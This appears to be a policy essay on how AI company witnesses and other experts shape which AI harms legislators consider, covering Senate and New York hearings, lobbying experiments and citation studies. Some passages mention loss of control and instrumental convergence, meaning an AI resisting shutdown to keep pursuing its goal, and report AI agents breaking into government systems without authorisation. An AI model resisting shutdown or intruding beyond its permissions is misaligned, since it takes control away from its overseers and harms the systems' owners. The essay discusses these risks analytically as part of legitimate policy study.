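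| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Both (jobs, copyright) | Witnesses (jobs) | Lawmakers (copyright, data centres, jobs) |
| AI system safety, including loss of control | Not found | Witnesses | Both |

Some gaps are probably smaller than they look. Margaret Mitchell, who testified in September 2024, helped lead Google's ethical AI team and has published on testing systems across demographic groups, so a full count would probably fill the first row for that hearing. New York's civil society witnesses are also underrepresented. The Public Advocate published his whole statement, but most other speakers left little record outside the transcript.

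### Four executives

The May 2025 hearing had the narrowest panel. Altman named no harms in his spoken opening, which Lima-Strong transcribed. He told senators that scientists were reporting big gains in productivity and that people were getting medical advice from ChatGPT, then spent most of his time on a story about learning to program in his attic in St Louis. MIT's list gives relying on AI in a medical emergency as an example of unsafe use. Altman presented much the same habit as a benefit, and a senator who had heard only his account would have little reason to ask about the risk.

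Lawmakers raised most of the harms themselves. Brown reported that members of both parties were worried about cybersecurity, data privacy and content that could confuse or mislead people. A senator asked Altman whether he would want his child's best friend to be an AI bot, and he said no. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary by the Washington government relations firm Tiber Creek Group, adds deepfakes, copyright and the workforce to the topics that came up, but doesn't mention discrimination or loss of control.

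Two subjects that took up much of the hearing appear on MIT's list as dangers, but the senators who led the hearing treated them as goals or shortages. One was energy. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said in her opening statement that data centres could soon account for up to 12% of electricity demand, and she wanted more power stations and electricians. MIT's researchers list the energy consumption of data centres as an environmental harm.

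The other was the race with China, which gave the hearing its title. MIT's list includes competitive races because they push developers to release unsafe systems. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to questioning the premise when he told the witnesses that "we need to understand what we're racing for". But he went on to say that the aim was for American values to prevail, so he still favoured winning.

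### Former insiders

The September 2024 panel had four witnesses who had worked in or around the industry and no longer spoke for a large AI company: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Mitchell; and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who was advising a California group on AI and elections. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and quotes OpenAI's definition of it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Saunders warned that such a system might carry out cyberattacks on its own or help someone create new biological weapons.

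Altman's written statement eight months later, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), also begins with AGI, but it calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and describes a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. This definition no longer mentions autonomy, the property that makes loss of control possible. OpenAI may have changed the definition for reasons unrelated to the Senate. Still, a senator who read only this statement would think of AGI as a clever tool rather than the system that acts on its own described in the earlier one.

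Saunders also told the senators that security "was not prioritized" while he was at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). He said that for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. A serving executive would have had an obvious reason to leave this out, and an outside professor would not have known it.

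The former insiders also disagreed with the executives about inevitability. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses insisted it was not too late for government to change the industry's direction. A year earlier, Nvidia had told the same subcommittee that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Both hearings had the same chair, so the difference came from the witnesses.

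Changing the witnesses didn't fill every gap, though. Nothing in the accounts of this hearing concerns people's dependence on chatbots, and former employees overlook some risks too. Saunders had worked on keeping advanced systems under control and, unsurprisingly, started with that.

### What each group put first in New York

New York invited both kinds of witness on the same day. The former employees, who went first, included Jacob Coxon from Anthropic, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI, according to the list Chen got from the speaker's office. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) says the panel described various risks and accused the companies of taking too little care to test for them before release. Coxon had resigned weeks earlier with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in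 September.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham of its Frontier Red Team. OpenAI, Meta and Google were due to send people who work on policy. The best-documented part of their testimony is their answers to Menin, in which none of the four could give a figure for the likelihood of a catastrophe or confirm that their company had liability insurance against one. EPIC contrasts this with the loud public warnings from the companies' leaders.

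The failure to answer the insurance question is more telling than the failure to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable figure for that chance, so "I don't know" was a reasonable reply. A policy director may well not know whether the company holds an insurance policy, but somebody at the company does, and the companies decided whom to send. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone, so members had no chance to ask it about any failure mode.

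EPIC started instead from harms already happening, titling its account of its testimony "Address the AI Harms Already Affecting New Yorkers". Its lawyer, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, spoke about the bills before the Council. She appeared roughly nine hours into the Council's video, which would have been about 8 p.m. Clark's newsletter on the hearing had gone out at about 5 p.m., and ABC News had also published its story on the insiders' warnings by then. Readers of that afternoon's news would have read about the end of the world but nothing from EPIC. The Chamber of Commerce testified in writing, and Tomkowitz dealt mainly with the cost of the bills.

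The Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, covered the most topics. In his statement (NYC Public Advocate, 2026), he prioritises protecting vulnerable people and limiting AI in critical systems. He also lists acts of violence that people planned with chatbots, preventable suicides, fake sexual images, scams that copy someone's likeness, the use of copyrighted work, and data centres built without regard for their neighbours. He complains that critics of AI have split into those who think AI has already won and those who deny it has any good use, when government could do something about it.

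Yet when he questioned the companies, Williams raised loss of control. He brought up instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. He said he had discussed with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how far AI might go to preserve itself.

So a lawmaker at a hearing on AI risk had learned about one of the gravest risks partly from a chatbot made by one of the companies testifying. Chatbots are trained on a great deal of writing about self-preservation, so what they say about it is poor evidence of what AI systems would do. But this one had plainly discussed the subject with him.

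### Two opposite complaints

Critics accuse industry testimony of hiding different problems. Some say it hides harms already happening, such as discrimination, pollution, and dependence on chatbots, which look small beside grand talk of future cures or catastrophes. Leach makes this argument about Blumenthal's hearings, and EPIC's title implies it. Others say the industry hides the possibility that it will lose control of what it's building. Toner told the Senate in 2024 that the biggest gap between insiders and the public was over AGI, which the leading companies treat as an entirely serious goal.

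The May 2025 hearing supports both sets of critics. Altman mentioned neither present harms nor loss of control in his opening statement, and the summaries of the rest contain no mention of loss of control and no sign that the executives brought up discrimination. The executives talked about infrastructure, exports and light regulation, so they weren't using one danger to distract from another.

The September 2024 hearing better supports the second complaint. Former OpenAI people described AGI and poor security in terms that the company's chief executive did not use when he returned to the Senate. Even so, company witnesses had raised extreme risks at earlier hearings. Amodei had warned the same subcommittee about biological attacks, and Altman had said he feared significant harm to the world, though only after another witness prompted him.

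The New York hearing complicates the claim that the companies crowd out discussion of present harms. Catastrophe dominated the early part of the day, but Menin and the former employees raised it, and the company staff were answering questions about it. Company leaders' warnings had helped to put it on the agenda, as EPIC says, but events had too. Chen notes that the hearing followed a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into systems without authorisation, including those of federal agencies.

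Much of the dispute is over whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Among the public, it may not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about extreme risks made people worry more about those risks but no less about immediate ones such as bias and misinformation.

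Hearings could still involve a trade-off even if public concern doesn't. A senator with five minutes can't ask about everything that worries the public, and a council can hear 106 speakers but have most of them talk after reporters have filed their stories. BetaNYC's timings could help check this by showing how many minutes went to each domain and whether members who asked about catastrophe also asked about anything else.

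The two groups of critics also want some of the same things. EPIC approvingly reported the former employees' complaint about careless testing and thought it more urgent as AI spreads. The Council's lead bill would require outside validation and a human-operated "kill switch". It could catch discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones if validators had to test for both. EPIC's criticism would be reasonable if they tested only for catastrophic risks.

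### Harms that the researchers miss too

Replacing executives with independent experts helps only if the experts know about the missing harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard, computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, argue that companies and technical researchers pay little attention to two important risks. One is deskilling, where people who hand tasks to AI lose the ability to do them or think them through on their own. The other is addiction, where people become attached to an AI system and dependent on it. Both would mostly come under human-computer interaction in MIT's list.

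Researchers searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and harmful content appeared from the start, and cyberattacks and weapons got more attention over the last two years. They called deskilling and addiction "distinctly underplayed". They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. In 2025, ten papers out of about 18,000 dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety as a whole. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

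They suggest five reasons:

- Companies work on the harms that existing law covers.
- Companies also put effort into what makes products trustworthy and pleasant to use, and have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use them less.
- An offensive sentence is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the industry's agenda, because the industry has the money, the computers and much of the talent.

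Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests heavily on their own perception, and they don't test it. Keyword searches can miss papers that use other words, and psychologists and education researchers, who study dependence and learning, mostly publish elsewhere. So the finding is about the people who build AI, who are also the technical experts a committee is most likely to call.

If the first reason is right, the omission could sustain itself, because companies study the harms that laws cover and lawmakers learn from companies which harms matter. A harm that both overlook would have trouble getting attention. Calling an academic computer scientist as a witness would not necessarily help, because the academic conferences have the same gap.

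But the table shows that dependence did come up. Lawmakers raised it at the 2025 and 2026 hearings, and they didn't need an AI researcher to tell them about it, since they have children and constituents and read about suicides in the news. Expert testimony probably matters more for problems that ordinary people can't see for themselves, such as weak security inside a company or a biased scoring system whose victims never find out why it turned them down. Deskilling may be closer to this kind of problem, because someone who gradually loses a skill may not notice.

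MIT's researchers have also applied their list to laws and other official documents. They had a language model rate about 1,000 of them, most of them American federal proposals, and found the widest coverage for subjects such as security flaws, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluing of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Lawmakers at New York's hearing talked about environmental harm, and other witnesses there may have raised the other four. The ratings are rough because the model tended to give documents too much credit when they used the language of governance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* calls the patterns "indicative". They do suggest that official texts generally give environmental harm little space, so its treatment in May 2025 wasn't peculiar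 to a panel of executives.

### Mentioning a harm while narrowing it

The privacy hearings that Ari Waldman studied for the 2021 book *Industry Unbound* show a larger problem with the test. More than fifteen of the hearings took place before the committee that Altman addressed in 2025.

The coverage test would count every one of those hearings as covering privacy, even though the executives always defined privacy as personal control. That definition lets companies collect nearly anything as long as somebody clicks "accept". Waldman argues that it also lets them say honestly that they care about privacy while doing little to protect it. He found the same idea of privacy in the reports and guidance of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, which often deferred to industry best practices.

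A better test would therefore record which causes and remedies speakers attach to a harm. For privacy, coders could check whether anyone mentioned limits on collecting data. For hiring software, they could check whether anyone proposed that employers show a tool measures ability to do the job, or whether speakers only discussed telling applicants that a machine had read their applications. This takes more judgement, so two coders would disagree more often.

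Waldman's case doesn't prove that executives taught senators to think this way. The idea that privacy means control is much older than the technology companies. Alan Westin, a law professor, defined it in similar terms in 1967, and American privacy law had relied on notice and consent for decades before 2015. The executives may have been repeating what senators already believed, since that version of privacy costs their companies least. Repetition at fifteen hearings could still have helped to keep senators from considering alternatives, but to show that it did, we'd need comparable hearings where someone argued for limiting data collection.

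### Whose omission is it?

Committees choose witnesses to suit a hearing's theme, and the theme determines which harms the hearing covers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) says the hearing would help find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". People who run data centres and make chips are sensible witnesses for that. *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, announced a hearing on guardrails to protect consumers from AI's harms, and the senators invited people with first-hand knowledge of those harms. Saunders and Kokotajlo had both signed an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies to let employees voice safety concerns publicly, so whoever invited them would have known what to expect from their testimony.

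So we can't tell from comparing the hearings alone whether the witnesses or the chairs account for the differences. Lawmakers' remarks and questions give some help. When members ask about a harm that the witnesses skipped, the omission didn't stop them from thinking of it. If a chair dismisses a harm before anyone has testified, the chair is responsible for its absence. The cause is harder to identify when neither witnesses nor members raise a harm. It could be that the subject didn't fit the theme, or that members didn't know enough to ask, and only the second would be narrowing by the experts.

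Most of the harms at the May 2025 hearing belong to the first case. The executives hadn't dwelt on privacy or misleading content, but members of both parties asked about them anyway. The answers may have been inadequate. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, describes the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". When members suggested that the government's standards institute could write standards for AI, Altman said that this might help but wasn't necessary, according to Lima-Strong.

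Discrimination is an example of the second case. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz mocked colleagues who wanted tests to guard against AI "discrimination", using verbal quotation marks around the word. He also complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Cruz was less willing to consider this failure mode than some of the companies were. He announced his remedy, a bill that would let companies try out AI under lighter rules, before Altman began to testify.

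The minority had some responsibility too, since Cantwell could have used her opening to talk about harms. Apart from a reference to bills on technical standards, she spoke mostly about chips, electricity and beating China, and she called it a "prideful moment for the Pacific Northwest" to have Altman and Smith there. The committee's leaders from both parties had therefore made competition the subject before any executive testified.

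The official record lists 29 sets of written questions that senators sent the four witnesses after the hearing, 24 of them from Democrats. Altman got seven sets from Democrats and two from Republicans. Minority members have less say over a hearing's theme, so they may use written questions to raise topics it left out. They may also have more questions for a panel that agrees with the majority. Either way, coding only the spoken part of a hearing misses some of what lawmakers wanted to know, so an extended test should include the written answers in the appendix.

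Loss of control seems to have been missing from both the questions and the testimony in May 2025. The hearing's theme could explain this, as could the executives' optimism, or the senators may have lost interest in a subject that had filled the news two years earlier. Comparing the same senator's questions at different hearings would help test these explanations. Amy Klobuchar questioned Altman as a member of Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023 and again at the Commerce Committee in 2025. If she and others in her position asked about extreme risks when critics sat on the panel, but not when only executives did, the witnesses would be the likelier cause. If their questions stayed the same, the choice of witnesses probably mattered less than what each senator already cared about.

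Timing would confound even that comparison. In September 2024 loss of control was a prediction, but by October 2026 AI agents had been breaking into government systems, so the New York council members would probably have asked about loss of control whoever testified.

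## Is the information good, and do lawmakers believe it?

The best argument for letting AI companies teach lawmakers is that the companies have facts nobody else has. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, then consulted it about what to disclose and when.

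*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US codebreaking agency, had called three days earlier for faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. University cryptographers could not have given this warning from the same evidence, because they didn't have the models. Outsiders also lack much of what a company learns when it tests a model or watches how customers use it. Logan Graham could tell the House about hackers who used Anthropic's model because Anthropic had caught them. A committee that refused to hear experts with a commercial interest would have to wait for somebody else to discover such things, possibly the attackers.

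Most legislators can't check a disclosure like this. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods, which is sensible because a full account would help anyone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses. Earlier the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers could examine that one, and judged it impractical.

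Officials and companies also struggled to explain how serious the problem was. On the day of the NSA's call, federal agencies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues write that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure of the severity, while Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity stocks rose. A state legislator reading the same news would probably have found the severity at least as hard to judge.

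The companies' statement also argues, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This policy argument may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the discovery itself, and it favours letting the companies continue this work. Someone could accept everything the companies reported about the weaknesses and still want the government to supervise the testing. So a company's disclosure can contain both valuable information and a framing, which listeners have to separate.

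### What businesses cite when they write to agencies

Most of what businesses tell the government is more routine, and outsiders can check how well they support it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the written comments that federal agencies received when they consulted the public about AI. Anyone could comment, and the comments were not testimony to legislators.

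The researchers found 40 consultations by ten agencies that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They removed comments shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns, which cut the total from 13,698 to 2,664. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers tested its accuracy on about a hundred comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length, repeat comments from the same organisation, and differences in how many citations each consultation attracted.

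The last column of the table applies the ratios to their estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources.

| Commenter | Sources cited compared with a business, at equal length | Approximate number of sources in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 4 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2–3 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 9 |
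| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9 |
| University | 2.40 | 10 |

Businesses cited less than trade associations, government bodies, civil society groups and universities, which didn't differ reliably from one another in how much they cited. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, a category that includes news stories and company blogs. For every 100 websites, they cited about 17 research articles, 32 government documents and six legal sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

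Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, but the two groups didn't reliably differ in how often they cited research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms offer informal evidence and the associations that represent them argue from law and government documents. Similarly, trade associations appear more often in Congress once there is a bill to discuss.

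Tran and colleagues also counted self-citations, where a commenter cites work by its own organisation. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once. Businesses did not stand out, although the researchers had expected them to self-cite most because an earlier study of the food industry had found that. Only 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

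The pattern is slightly different for research articles alone. Universities cited their own research most, in 40% of the works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. (The paper's discussion says at one point that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the paper's counts contradict this.) Preprints (papers that no journal or conference had yet reviewed) made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. This comparison rests on only 117 business self-citations, and Tran and colleagues suggest it for further study. Preprints were common among all types of commenter and made up 42% of all research citations, probably because AI research moves quickly and most of it appears first as preprints.

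Self-citation can be a problem for officials because the same organisation may make a claim, supply the evidence and have an interest in the claim being true, with no reviewer in between. It isn't necessarily a fault, though, since whoever ran an experiment is often the right person to report it.

Citation counts are a crude measure of quality. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used each source, so a citation added as padding counts as much as a citation to a decisive experiment. A company describing what it saw in its own tests may have nothing to cite. If Anthropic and OpenAI had sent an agency a comment about their cryptographic discovery, it could have been the most important one in the file without citing any sources. The count does measure how easily a reader can trace a claim to something outside the comment, and on average, business comments did worse by that measure.

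Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. In the law professor Wendy Wagner's version of that theory, well-resourced firms gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material, but in this case businesses didn't supply more technical evidence than other commenters. Companies may prefer to share sensitive or persuasive information in private meetings, as Anthropic did when it briefed a House committee about Mythos, so the public comments may understate what officials learn from industry.

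The ratios may also differ for testimony. Members of Congress don't hear footnotes when a witness speaks, and Heather left out his source, PwC, when he spoke. Committee staff choose their witnesses, whereas an agency takes whatever it is sent. Researchers could run the same analysis on written testimony to Congress, much of which is public.

### The same briefing from a lobbyist and a staffer

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether expert information from lobbyists changes what legislators do. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, working with real lobbyists on real legislation. One legislature, in the Southeast, has few staff and low salaries, while the other, in the Northeast, is full-time and well paid. In each experiment, they randomly chose which legislators would get the information or which bills it would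 cover.

| Experiment | Who supplied the information | What legislators received | Sign of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast, 2016 (81 legislators) | A veterans' advocate or a legislative staffer | A briefing in person on four of 16 veterans' bills | Cosponsoring the bill |
| Northeast, 2016 (210 legislators) | A private college's lobbyist | A one-page report by email on a budget item | A tweet |
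| Northeast, 2017 (206 legislators) | The same lobbyist | The same kind of report, by email and post | A tweet |
| Northeast, 2018 (196 legislators) | The president of an association of colleges | An email about student aid | A tweet |

The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four. In the first three, support was one to three percentage points lower among the legislators they lobbied, a difference that could easily be chance. In the last, no legislator in either group tweeted.

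In the first experiment, a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus also gave other legislators the same policy information as the advocate. The staffer's briefings made legislators about four percentage points more likely to support a bill. Roughly one in six legislators supported a given bill without a briefing, so this was a relative increase of about a quarter.

A simple comparison of averages suggested a much larger effect, of more than ten points, because of bad luck in the random draw. Two of the 16 bills were popular anyway, and they turned up disproportionately often among the staffer's briefings. Suppose that half of legislators cosponsor a popular bill and a tenth cosponsor an unpopular one, whatever anyone tells them. If half of the staffer's briefings are on the popular bill, 30% of them will end in a cosponsorship. If only a fifth of the comparison cases involve that bill,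 the rate there will be 18%. The staffer will seem to have added 12 points without changing anyone's mind. The researchers removed this distortion by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, which gave them the estimate of four points.

The staffer's effect has been found more than once. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reported an experiment from the previous year in the same legislature, in which staff briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%, or about five percentage points. One briefing criticized a bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. So legislators responded to the content of the briefing, not just to the attention. The briefings also widened disagreement, because they convinced legislators already inclined to support a bill but not those inclined against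 it.

Camp and colleagues attribute the difference between the two messengers to credibility, which nonpartisan staff may have and outside advocates may lack. That would be a good reason for legislatures to employ their own experts. But the experiment compared one staffer with one advocate, so their personal skills could explain some of the gap. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer describes giving the earlier briefings in person to about 75 legislators. Camp and colleagues say the same staffer took part in the 2016 experiment, so the more persuasive messenger may have been one of the researchers.

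The advocate was also a poor stand-in for an AI company. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who cared about veterans' bills and had no obvious commercial interest in them. Legislators still failed to respond to him, so suspicion of commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. The other two lobbyists worked for colleges, which few people regard as sinister.

We can learn less from the experiments with tweets than their size suggests, because legislators rarely tweet support and can be persuaded without doing so. In the Northeastern legislature, those who had heard from the lobbyist in neither 2016 nor 2017 tweeted support only 2.4% of the time. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may work behind the scenes. They also cite an experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions when they took a staff member to dinner,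 but not when they lobbied in the capitol. The setting may therefore have mattered when Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to House members over dinner in 2023, although a demonstration to 60 people differs a good deal from a meal with one.

### Stories and facts in an inbox

The best experiment on how legislators react to information about AI measured their attention to it and did not involve an AI company. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They report the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023).

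Each office got one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. Schiff and Schiff write in their summary that the stories included the growing rivalry between the US and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. They counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, signed up for a webinar or attended one.

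Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as about equal. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the other two. The ethical version did as well as the economic one in both parties.

Penn State researchers found something similar on substance use. In each of five randomised trials, they sent several thousand emails to legislators active on the issue, and they concluded that personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention (Penn State, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*).

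If stories get lawmakers' attention as well as expertise does, companies' technical knowledge gives them less of an advantage than one might expect. Amba Kak could tell a House subcommittee about a boy's suicide without access to any company's models. But executives tell stories too, as Altman did in 2025 about learning to program.

The study doesn't show whether anyone believed the emails. Clicking on a link takes a second, and in many offices a staff member may have done it. The sender was also a nonpartisan think tank, so we don't know how legislators would have treated the same fact sheet from OpenAI. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the experiment with different senders.

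Legislative offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which suggests that they wanted help with a new subject. But offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least information may be the hardest to reach by email.

### Does Congress follow the public's framing?

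Lawmakers also pick up ideas about AI from the wider public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to sort the tweets into three frames, which could overlap: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. Schiff then tested whether more public tweets in a given week were associated with more tweets from members of Congress.

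In weeks when the public tweeted substantially more than usual (by one standard deviation), members of Congress tweeted about AI in general 22% more than their weekly average, and about innovation 20% more. The increases for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) were not statistically reliable. Congress had little effect on the public in return.

Members of Congress wrote on average fewer than seven tweets about AI a week, so a 22% rise is one or two more. Fewer than two a week were about ethics. With so few tweets, the study could easily have missed a real effect on ethics, and the gap between 20% and 13% could be chance. Schiff also warns against reading the results as strictly causal, since a news event could prompt both groups to tweet in the same week. People who use #AI aren't typical of the public, and some of them presumably work in the industry.

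Congress changed how it framed AI without the public leading it. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, and the share that used the competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter. Schiff suggests that members may look to military and geopolitical experts on competition. Companies could have been another source, but the study didn't track what they said.

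According to Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity, which followed the release of new generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. It is hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of the models, because the models were new and surprising and ministers could see them working. The case also concerns a government, and a legislature of several hundred members may take longer to agree on a change.

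### Whom legislators say they want to hear

In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They asked them to rank seven possible sources of advice on AI, including private companies, academics, advocacy groups and the public.

Republicans ranked companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the biggest difference between the parties. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government and international bodies. But both parties, on average, ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competitiveness. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% of legislators said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. That was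 a year before ChatGPT came out, so legislators already had views on AI before executives testified in 2023.

Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. People also don't always do what they say in surveys. Two Colorado bills from the same study give some idea of what happens in practice.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
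|---|---|---|
| Industry witnesses against the bill, or asking for major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | Clearview AI, Security Industry Association |
| Academic witnesses | None | Six, all in favour |
| Users of the technology | United against it | Divided |
| Result | Passed on a party-line vote | Passed with some Republican support |

Both bills passed over industry's objections. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped win over Republicans in 2022. They also think Clearview AI had little lobbying experience and got no consistent support from the police and others who used such tools. They expect AI developers to become better organised. Two bills are too few to show how much the witnesses mattered, though. The insurance bill regulated private companies and the debate centred on racial discrimination, so it would probably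 have split the parties whoever testified.

Members of Congress don't simply defer to independent experts either. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, analysed hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and found that members of both parties grandstand more, using their questions to make a point instead of to learn, when the witness comes from a university or think tank. The effect is stronger for think tanks and on polarised subjects. Republicans also engaged less analytically with such witnesses, particularly university scholars. These witnesses score near the top on a measure of analytical language from earlier work by Ban and colleagues, so members don't necessarily engage most analytically with the most analytical testimony.

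The parties rarely cite the same research. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Furnas and others, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks were cited by both sides. If evidence about AI divides in the same way, a company will more easily persuade a committee whose majority already agrees with it, as the legislative subsidy theory predicts.

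### How far a sceptical lawmaker is protected

People who doubt that industry testimony narrows the law often reply that lawmakers know an AI company wants lighter rules, or rules that suit it, and discount what it tells them. There is a simple way to work out how much they should discount it.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that reliable tests for dangerous AI abilities exist. A company that would dislike compulsory testing says they don't. If the company would say this whether or not it was true, the senator has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. Now suppose outsiders can check the claim and embarrass the company if it is false. The company might then make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and only 30% of the time when it is false. After hearing it, the senator should be 75% confident that no reliable tests exist, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

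An interested source can still be informative if someone can check its claims or if it will need the listener's trust again. Camp and colleagues mention both conditions. The government could check the cryptography disclosure because the NSA employs its own cryptographers. A committee with no technical staff is much closer to the 50% case. If it distrusts everything a company says, it will also miss true warnings, which is a real problem when only the company can give them.

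More basically, discounting works only on claims that somebody makes. A senator can distrust a vendor's praise of its hiring software and still never consider that the software might mark down applicants from distant neighbourhoods. To suspect the omission, the senator must already know what is missing, or at least what to ask. At the New York hearing, the companies' failure to answer about insurance came to light only because Menin asked about it.

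The experiments don't settle whether industry experts narrow the risks that lawmakers consider. Camp and colleagues measured support for largely final bills, and say that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators set the agenda or draft the text. Schiff and Schiff measured clicks. None of the researchers asked legislators which harms a law should cover. Yet corporations testify disproportionately before there is a bill, when lawmakers can still decide which harms to include.

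AI may also be less familiar to legislators than veterans' benefits or student aid. Most legislators have known veterans and been students, and they have opinions that a one-page report won't change. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March poll in which most of the 40 Ohio legislators who replied said they used AI in their work, but confusion persisted about how to regulate it and who should do so. People without settled views are probably easier to influence, but that is true for anyone who teaches them, including campaigners, academics and former employees, so it doesn't show that companies would gain the most.

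To get closer to an answer, researchers could randomly assign state legislators to receive a briefing on AI from a company employee, a university researcher or a former insider, or to receive no briefing. A month later they could ask all of them, without prompting, which harms an AI bill should address. If the company's group named fewer harms than the university's, that might only mean the university researcher had mentioned more. The group with no briefing would show which harms legislators think of unaided. This comparison matters because a company briefing that leaves out three serious harms might still teach legislators about five they had never heard of.

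## Does the framing reach the text of bills?

Legislators do change AI bills at companies' request, and California's SB 1047 is the best-documented example. In July 2024 Anthropic asked a committee for changes, and in August the committee made some of them. It is harder to show that such changes remove whole failure modes from a bill, or that legislators would have written something different if the company had said nothing.

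### How to trace a request

1. List the harms and the duties in the bill as introduced. Keep them on separate lists, because a later version can cover every harm in the first one while requiring developers to do much less about it.
2. Collect what companies asked for in testimony and letters, with dates.
3. Compare each version of the bill with the one before.
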